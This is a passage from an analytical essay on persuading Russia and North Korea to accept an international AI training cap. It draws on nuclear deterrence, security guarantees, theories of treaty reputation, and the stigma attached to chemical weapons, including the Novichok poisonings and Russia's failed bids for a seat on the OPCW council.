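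In spring 2018, a dispute over the "Libya model" nearly wrecked the first meeting between Trump and Kim Jong Un. Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, had recommended the model for North Korea. Kim Kye Gwan, a senior North Korean diplomat, replied that his country was not Libya or Iraq, which he said had met a miserable fate, and threatened to reconsider the summit.

Kim drew a similar conclusion from the war in Iran. In June 2026 he told his party that using North Korea's position as a nuclear state was the only way to cope with an unpredictable world, according to AsiaOne's *Kim says North Korea will exercise its position as nuclear state* (2026). He said reality had once again proved all of the country's political choices right, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN, which cited Bloomberg's report on remarks published by KCNA. Vesti reported that he also blamed American policy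 for worsening the bloodshed in the Middle East.

North Korea has said much less about the Budapest assurances. Citing them would support its argument, but Russia broke them, and Kim has sent troops to fight on Russia's side.

Officials may use these cases to justify a decision made for other reasons. North Korea was separating plutonium by 1990 and tested a bomb in 2006, five years before Gaddafi fell, so his fate cannot explain why it started. Prestige at home matters too, and the weapons have helped to win aid. But North Korea has given much the same explanation under two leaders, and Vladimir Putin seems to accept it. In 2017 he said that North Koreans would "eat grass" before giving up the programme if they did not feel safe, and he mentioned what had happened to Saddam.

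North Korea declared its nuclear status irreversible in a 2022 law. It now wants talks on reducing arms instead of giving them up, according to The News International's *Kim Jong Un defends North Korea's nuclear status* (2026). *North Korea plays US-China rivalry card to justify 'irreversible' nuclear status* (Park, 2026) cites analysts who think the country is seeking Russian and Chinese support to head off any new pressure to disarm.

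### Threatening a state that can retaliate

Syria, Iraq, Libya and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other governments threatened or attacked them. But Russia has more than 5,000 warheads, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that North Korea has about 60. North Korean law allows a nuclear strike if the country's leaders think an attack on them or on important strategic targets is imminent, and they could easily mistake a raid on a data centre for the start of a larger attack.

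North Korea was hard to threaten even before it had a usable bomb. In 1994 the Pentagon drew up plans to destroy the reactor at Yongbyon. Officials expected the raid to succeed but thought it could start a war in which North Korean artillery would kill huge numbers of people in and around Seoul, so they chose to negotiate.

The decision to strike is now much more demanding. Suppose a coalition believes that a North Korean project has a 2% chance of producing a fatal superintelligence, and that a strike would cut the risk to 1%. If its leaders considered nuclear war equally bad, they should attack only if the chance of causing one was below 1%. For a project very likely to succeed, the same reasoning could favour a strike even against Russia. Moscow and Pyongyang can make the same calculation, so they would probably not believe a threat to strike a small or early project.

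But nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged long-range bombers from Russia's nuclear forces. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. These attacks came from a country Russia was already fighting, and a strike by the United States or China would be far more dangerous. Covert sabotage or the seizure of a cargo of chips would carry less risk than an airstrike, however, and the coalition's threats would be more believable if they began with such measures.

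An attack on North Korea could also draw in its allies. Russia is bound by its 2024 treaty with North Korea, and China has had a defence treaty with the country since 1961. If China belonged to the coalition, it would have to decide which commitment came first. It could tell Pyongyang in advance that the defence treaty would not protect a project to build superintelligence. That warning might deter Kim more than another American threat, because it would remove Chinese protection without military action.

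### A guarantee they might believe

Kim has no reason to value another American security promise much more than the three North Korea has already received. In 1994 the United States agreed to give formal assurances that it would not threaten or use nuclear weapons against North Korea. In 2005 it stated that it had no intention of attacking or invading the country with nuclear or conventional weapons. In 2018 Trump committed to providing unspecified security guarantees.

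An AI coalition has one large advantage over those earlier negotiators because it does not need North Korea or Russia to give up nuclear weapons. Gaddafi and the Ukrainians had to trust other governments' promises once their programmes or warheads were gone. A state that accepted a training cap would keep its existing means of defence, so it could join without trusting the coalition much. However, the coalition would have to keep AI limits strictly separate from nuclear disarmament. If American officials used AI inspections to press for denuclearisation, Kim would probably expel the inspectors.

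The cap on the leading powers could work as a security guarantee. Russian and North Korean commanders have reason to fear that much better AI would help the United States find their mobile missiles or disable their communications, leaving them unable to retaliate. A limit that really bound the United States would reduce that danger. Russia would want to check US compliance for itself, but under MIRI's plan only the United States and China run independent verification efforts with full access to the agreement's data.

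It also matters who gives the guarantee. In 1962, the United States promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. Nobody signed a treaty, and Cuba refused the inspections that were supposed to be part of the deal, but the United States did not invade during the rest of the Cold War. Cuba had a powerful ally that would have treated an invasion as a breach of the deal. China could play the same role for North Korea by promising to defend it if it were attacked while respecting the AI limit. Russia has no stronger ally to protect it, so its security would have to rest mostly on its own weapons.

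The coalition could also make narrower promises that are easier to check. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, despite several rounds of fighting. The coalition could offer holdouts a similar agreement for data centres, promising not to attack any site that a state had declared and opened to inspectors. Undeclared sites would have no such protection, so a government would be safer declaring its chips than hiding them.

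Such a list could become a set of targets if the promise failed. That risk is smaller for large data centres, which satellites can already see, than for Iran's missing uranium. The coalition could further reduce the fear of attack by using Chinese inspectors in North Korea and forbidding strikes while an inspection is scheduled or under way. Israel began bombing Iran on the day inspectors were due at Isfahan, so a state asked to admit inspectors would probably want that rule in writing.

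## Reputation and stigma

A written promise not to bomb an inspected site, like a limit on AI, is worth little if a government can break it without losing anything. Whether Russia or North Korea would lose anything by becoming known as a violator depends on how other governments would view them and respond. Diplomats tend to call any such loss "reputational", but the word covers three different things.

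A state's reputation for keeping agreements is how far other governments expect it to keep its promises, given its past conduct. Its standing is how far they accept it as a respectable member of international society, reflected in invitations, votes and seats on governing bodies. Stigma attaches to a weapon or practice, whoever uses it. A state can lose standing by invading a neighbour even if it has kept every arms treaty it signed. Because of stigma, a state that never promised to give up nerve gas may still not want to be caught using it.

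### What a broken promise costs

The American law professor Andrew Guzman argues in *Reputation and International Law* (2008) that a good record is valuable because it makes a government's promises believable. Other states will make agreements with it that they would refuse to make with a habitual cheat. Thompson, reviewing Guzman's book on the subject, explains that the theory also includes reciprocity, where other states stop cooperating in return, and retaliation, where they punish the violator. Brewster, a critic of the theory, describes reputation in Guzman's account as a kind of collateral that a state puts at risk when it signs a treaty.

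Suppose a government would gain 5 by breaking a promise, and it hopes to make ten more agreements worth 4 each. If the violation leads other states to refuse two of those agreements, the government loses 8 and is better off keeping its promise. If they refuse only one, it loses 4 and breaks the promise. The theory therefore depends on how much the damage to a government's reputation from violating one agreement carries over to others.

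*Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones, 2002) argues that the harm to a state's reputation from breaking a treaty does not spread far. If each state had a single reputation, it would have a strong reason to comply with all its treaties about equally, but states often keep some and break others. The paper gives the example of a teenager you have known for years who botches a website he promised to build. You wouldn't let him tutor your daughter in programming, but you would still let him look after your house.

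According to Downs and Jones, a violation should change expectations only about agreements that the same kinds of pressure make hard to keep and that the violator values no more than the one it broke. A government that breaks a treaty it values highly will probably break a less valuable one under the same pressure, but a government that breaks a treaty it values little may still keep more valuable ones. The Soviet government, for example, refused in 1918 to pay the tsars' foreign debts, yet it became known between the wars for repaying its own trade credits on time.

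Some historical evidence suggests that reputation matters within a single field. In *The Costs of Reneging* (2008), the political scientist Douglas Gibler found that national leaders who had violated their alliance commitments were less likely to form new alliances than leaders who had honoured them. This may be partly because leaders who abandon allies want fewer of them. The finding is consistent with both Downs and Jones's view and Guzman's, because it covers only the effect of broken alliances on later ones.

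*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* proposes a further reputational penalty in security matters. States signalled restraint by joining security institutions after the Second World War, so a state that breaks such commitments looks dangerous as well as unreliable. Its neighbours may then arm against it, even if they never planned to sign an agreement with it.

### How poison gas became shameful

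Governments condemned poison gas before anyone had used it on a large scale. Most of the great powers promised at The Hague in 1899 not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and its defenders argued that it had fired no forbidden projectiles. By common estimates, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, more than half of them Russian.

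The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war. In the Second World War, both sides in Europe had large stocks but did not use them on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation was one reason. Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that it cannot fully explain this restraint, and that gas had also become a weapon that states calling themselves civilised were not supposed to use.

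The stigma against chemical weapons has depended on who used them. Iraq attacked Iranian troops and its own Kurdish citizens with them in the 1980s, and governments that wanted Iran to lose the war did little about it.

A survey experiment on nuclear weapons suggests that stigma can weaken when a weapon becomes more useful. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans a mock news story about a terrorist group building a nuclear bomb in Syria. Respondents chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on the group's laboratory, and the researchers varied how likely each was to work. When the two were equally effective, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When it was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. The public's survey answers may not predict what leaders would do, but the result is a reason not to rely on shame to restrain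 a government that expects a large military advantage.

### The Novichok poisonings

In September 2017 Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, a stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes that had been the largest in the world. Six months later, in Salisbury, England, attackers smeared a nerve agent on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. The agent was a Novichok, one of a family that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Skripal and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that summer after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the agent, which the attackers had discarded.

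Britain identified the Salisbury attackers as officers of Russian military intelligence. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Vladimir Putin must have authorised the operation. Russia has always denied involvement, and two of the suspects told RT they had gone to the city to see the cathedral spire.

More than 25 countries expelled about 150 Russian officials, and Russia expelled a similar number in return. The United States restricted exports of sensitive technology to Russia, and a year later it restricted lending to the Russian government. In June 2018 members of the CWC voted 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. They then added Novichok agents to the convention's strictest list. Russia supported this and proposed some of the additions itself.

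The longer list took effect in June 2020. In August the opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia, and OPCW laboratories found that he had been poisoned with another Novichok nerve agent. It closely resembled the newly listed agents but was not on the list. Russia again denied responsibility, and the European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on Russian officials and a research institute.

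The penalties for Salisbury did not end the use of Novichok. They may have made it harder to use abroad, because the expulsions removed many Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. No Novichok attack outside Russia has been publicly confirmed since 2018, but Russian agents had other ways to kill people and may not have needed a nerve agent.

Most of these penalties were retaliation rather than a loss of reputation in Guzman's sense, which would have led other states to refuse new agreements. The United States extended New START, its last treaty limiting Russian long-range nuclear weapons, for five years in February 2021, a month before it punished Russia for poisoning Navalny. Germany kept supporting a new gas pipeline from Russia until February 2022. Neither government treated the poisonings as evidence about whether Russia would keep agreements on missiles or gas,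 as Downs and Jones would predict.

### Russia's lost seat in The Hague

The clearest loss of standing came at the OPCW itself, where Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council. The council's 41 members serve two-year terms and oversee how states carry out the convention. Russia had always had a seat until November 2023, when it fell one vote short of the 66 it needed, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*. It has lost the council election every year since.

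| Year | Votes for Russia | Eastern European states elected |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 65 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine |
| 2024 | 56 | Czech Republic (128), North Macedonia (86) |
| 2025 | 51 | Slovenia (122), Slovakia (107), Ukraine (99) |
| 2026 | 46 | Poland (117), Estonia (111) |

*Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (Krychkovska, 2025) reports Ukraine's victory in 2025, which Russia's state agency TASS did not mention. UNN reported the 2026 count from Ukraine's foreign ministry, and Russian state media confirm the defeat.

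The steady fall suggests that Russia is losing support, though it faced different rivals for the seats each year. It still has a substantial following. If every state that voted in 2026 cast both of its votes, about 137 states voted and a third of them chose Russia.

It is hard to tell what the voters were punishing. The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected* attributed the first defeat to both the invasion of Ukraine and violations of the chemical weapons convention. After the second defeat, Ukraine's foreign ministry said that a Russian grenade and soil samples it had submitted had been a crucial argument, according to Ukrainska Pravda (2024). But Ukraine submitted them a year after Russia lost its seat, so they cannot explain the first defeat.

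Russia cares enough about the seat to keep running for it, and it has stayed in the convention after four defeats, although each one gave it an excuse to leave. Vesti reported that its ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained in November that states with common military and political interests now hold more than a third of the council. Important decisions need a two-thirds majority, so a bloc of that size could stop any of them.

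### Chemical agents in Ukraine

While Russia was campaigning for the seat, its troops were reportedly using chemical agents in Ukraine. In May 2024 the United States accused them of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but the convention forbids it as a method of warfare. Soldiers use it to drive enemy troops out of trenches into the open, where shells and drones can kill them.

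OPCW experts confirmed that grenades and soil from Ukrainian front-line positions contained CS, a common tear gas, but were not tasked with identifying who had used it. In July 2025, Dutch and German intelligence agencies said that Russian use of chemical agents, including chloropicrin, had become widespread. Ukraine had counted more than 4,613 Russian chemical attacks by November 2024, according to Babel's *Russia was again not accepted into the Executive Council*. That figure comes from a country at war and is hard to check, but at least one Russian unit, the 810th Naval Infantry Brigade, boasted on social media in December 2023 that its drones were dropping tear-gas grenades.

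The Russian government denies breaking the convention and accuses Ukraine of doing so. It has sent the OPCW about 40 notes on the subject in three years and hopes that the organisation's experts will visit Russia in 2027, according to Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026). Vesti reported that in July Tarabrin alleged that Ukrainian forces had fired munitions containing chloropicrin in January and April.

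### What denial proves

Supporters of the convention can take some comfort from these denials, because a government that felt free to use chemical weapons would not bother to lie about it. Sceptics can reply that a government loses nothing by lying. Morse and Pratt (2019) describe how accused states protect their image in two stages. The states first deny the accusation or call the violation an accident, then try to convince people that it won't happen again, for instance by playing down its seriousness or recommitting to the rules. The two main cases in the study are Sweden and Israel, both accused of breaking the international ban on torture. Russia's behaviour fits the pattern fairly well, though its main tactic is to accuse the other side.

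A government's denial does not show how much it fears stigma, since it would deny a violation whether it expected serious consequences or only embarrassment. What it gives up to keep the denial plausible is better evidence. There is no good evidence that Russia has used nerve agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, although its scientists know how to make them. It has reportedly used agents that also have police or industrial uses and are easier to explain away. This suggests that the stigma against chemical weapons still restricts which chemicals Russia uses and how openly. But the army may also see little need for nerve agents, which would endanger its own advancing soldiers and might bring NATO closer to the war.

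The norm against chemical weapons may limit the worst violations without preventing smaller ones. That is valuable because tear gas kills far fewer people than sarin. Such a norm helps less where a single violation could be catastrophic.

### North Korea's nerve agent and its nuclear museum

On 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong Nam, Kim Jong Un's half-brother, at Kuala Lumpur airport. He died on the way to hospital. The women said North Korean agents had tricked them into thinking it was a television prank. North Korea denied any role, suggested that he had died of a heart attack and would not confirm his identity.

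Malaysia, which had been one of the few countries to admit North Koreans without visas, cancelled that arrangement and expelled North Korea's ambassador. North Korea then stopped Malaysians in Pyongyang from leaving, and Malaysia released Kim Jong Nam's body and let three wanted North Koreans go in exchange for nine of its citizens. In March 2018 the United States imposed sanctions for the use of a chemical weapon, but they added little to those already in force. Three months later Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore.

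North Korea's denial that it used VX to murder someone in a foreign airport is weak evidence of a stigma on VX, because any government would deny such a murder, whatever the weapon. Its denial that it has the large chemical weapons stockpile South Korea attributes to it is stronger evidence. North Korea has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so having the weapons would not break a treaty promise, and admitting to a large stockpile might frighten an enemy, which is usually the point of having one. Kim may be unwilling to admit to it because chemical weapons are shameful, or he may see no need to because his enemies already assume he has them.

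Kim Jong Un is open about North Korea's nuclear weapons. In October 2026 he opened a museum that displays nuclear missiles alongside drones and other arms, according to *Kim Jong Un opens new weapons museum* (Zwirko, 2026). On 25 November he toured nuclear sites and called the country's nuclear status "absolutely inviolable", according to *NKorea's Kim Urges Wider Tactical Nuclear Weapons Deployment on Facility Tour* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). *Kim Jong Un inspects nuke facilities, says not seeking 'recognition' from anyone* (Zwirko, 2026) reports that he rejected the idea of asking other countries to recognise that status. He also promised a "super-powerful" response to any attempt to use international law against North Korea's sovereignty, according to *Top DPRK leader inspects nuclear materials production sites* (Xinhua, 2026).

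A government can be indifferent to the law and still see one weapon as a source of pride and another as something to hide. Five respected powers openly have nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may have chemical ones. But North Korea can drop its disapproval of a weapon when it wants that weapon. In April it tested missiles with cluster warheads, which it had previously condemned, according to *North Korea tests missiles armed with cluster bombs and fragmentation mines* (Reddy, 2026).

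### Why the nuclear tests stopped

North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century. It never signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty has not entered into force, but most other states had stopped testing by 1996, and India and Pakistan stopped in 1998. North Korea broke this informal moratorium six times between 2006 and September 2017. There was no sign of a seventh test by early December 2026.

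In April 2018 Kim announced that he would stop testing nuclear devices and intercontinental missiles. At the end of 2019 he said he no longer felt bound by this pledge. North Korea launched a full-range intercontinental missile in March 2022 and has launched more since, but it has not resumed nuclear tests. A wish to be known for keeping promises can't explain why it resumed only the missile tests, because Kim had promised to stop both.

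China's attitude probably explains part of why North Korea has kept testing missiles but has not tested a nuclear weapon since 2017. That year's nuclear test shook buildings across the Chinese border, and Beijing then supported severe sanctions. In May 2022, however, China and Russia vetoed new sanctions that the United States had proposed over missile tests. Kim could reasonably expect his neighbours to excuse missiles more readily than a nuclear explosion. Part of the reason may also be technical, since engineers have to fly a new missile to find out whether it works, while six nuclear tests may have taught them most of what they needed.

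Russia ratified the test-ban treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Putin said this put Russia in the same position as the United States, which signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia remained a signatory and kept its monitoring stations running, and nobody has publicly detected a Russian nuclear explosion since the last Soviet test in 1990. The withdrawal weakened Russia's legal commitment, but its behavior stayed the same. North Korea changed its behavior without making any legal commitment. A coalition that judged either state only by its treaty commitments would have misjudged how that state was behaving.

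### Why building superintelligence is not yet shameful

Breaking an AI limit would not at first carry the kind of stigma that using chemical weapons does. Many scientists condemn attempts to build superintelligence, but companies use the word to attract investors, and the Trump administration has made "super intelligence" its official name for AI. Washington would find it difficult to persuade Moscow that superintelligence is disgraceful while using the word for its own technology policy. Military AI also carries prestige, and Kim shows off AI-equipped drones as a national achievement. Russia, North Korea and the United States all voted against UN texts on autonomous weapons in 2025.

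The 1899 declaration shows that governments can condemn a weapon before it has harmed many people, and that they can easily get around the wording. Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* that a rule against all gas is simple, whereas a rule permitting some gas raises questions about how much and where. A training cap of 10²⁴ operations is a rule of the second kind, and hardly anyone would be horrified by a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴.

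People may find it easier to condemn a kind of conduct than the breach of a numerical cap. Rules against secret training runs, for example, or against AI systems designed to escape human control, would stigmatise behaviour that few governments would want to defend in public. But inspectors would still need the cap, because they can count chips more easily than they can judge a designer's intentions.

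Violations would also be harder to prove. Independent laboratories can identify traces of a nerve agent, yet Russia has still persuaded some governments to doubt their findings. A training run leaves no such traces, so the best evidence might come from an intelligence agency that won't reveal its sources. Suppose a government would lose 10 units of goodwill if a violation were proven, the coalition detects half of all violations, and the states that believe the evidence account for 40% of that goodwill. The expected loss is then only 2 units. If China confirmed the evidence and raised that share to 80%, the expected loss would double to 4.

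### Whose opinion counts

Russia has already lost most of its Western goodwill, so further disapproval from Britain or Germany would do it little harm. It has more reason to care about the opinions of China, India, the Gulf states and the developing countries whose votes it seeks at the UN. In late November 2026, Russia won 79 votes in a General Assembly committee for its draft on AI governance, in the same week that only 46 states voted for it to join the OPCW council. The comparison is rough, because one vote was about a text and the other about a candidate, and only the election was by secret ballot. But it fits Downs and Jones's argument well, since many governments that would not trust Russia to oversee chemical weapons apparently supported its ideas about AI.

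Under their first condition, Russia's record on chemical weapons is weak evidence of whether it would comply with a training cap, because governments poison defectors and train large models under largely different pressures. Its record of answering inspectors with denials and counter-accusations is more relevant, because a training cap would also depend on cooperation with inspectors.

China's opinion matters most to North Korea. Kim says he doesn't want recognition, but each time China leaves denuclearisation out of its statements about North Korea, as it did after his December visit, the country's nuclear weapons seem a little more normal. If Chinese officials treated an attempt to build superintelligence as a disgrace, or just raised it at every meeting, Kim would have more reason to listen than if the United States made the same criticism. Russia's opinion matters second most, but Russia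 is unlikely to shame Kim for something it might want to do too.

Developing countries could strengthen or weaken a stigma against breaking AI limits. Many of them resent the NPT's unequal rules, and an AI limit that let the United States and China keep the most powerful models could provoke the same resentment. Breaking the limit might even raise a government's standing. Abdul Qadeer Khan became a national hero in Pakistan for helping to build a bomb that the nuclear powers had told the country not to build.

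### A rule written without Russia

Russia rarely denies using weapons covered by bans it never accepted. It has not joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, and it uses such mines on a large scale in Ukraine. But it denies using chemical weapons, which it helped to ban. Helping to write that ban did not make Russia obey it, but it left Russian officials having to dispute whether violations occurred. If the United States and China wrote an AI limit alone, Russia could instead reject it as a rule made by others, as its diplomats already do with American technology sanctions.

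One advantage of open defiance over secret cheating, for a coalition, is that inspectors don't have to search for it. But secrecy also hinders a project, and an openly defiant Russia could advertise for engineers and celebrate each new model as a victory over foreign domination.

Giving Russia a part in the drafting would make that harder, and so would giving it a seat on the governing body. If members can vote a violator off, as they did in the OPCW elections, Russia has something to lose by cheating. But Moscow would expect its opponents to use that power over an unrelated dispute, and would value the seat less from the start. The reserved seats in the If Anyone Builds It draft avoid this problem, but they would keep a proven violator on the council. One compromise would be to guarantee the seat but suspend its vote if inspectors, including Chinese ones, confirmed a breach of the AI limit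 itself.
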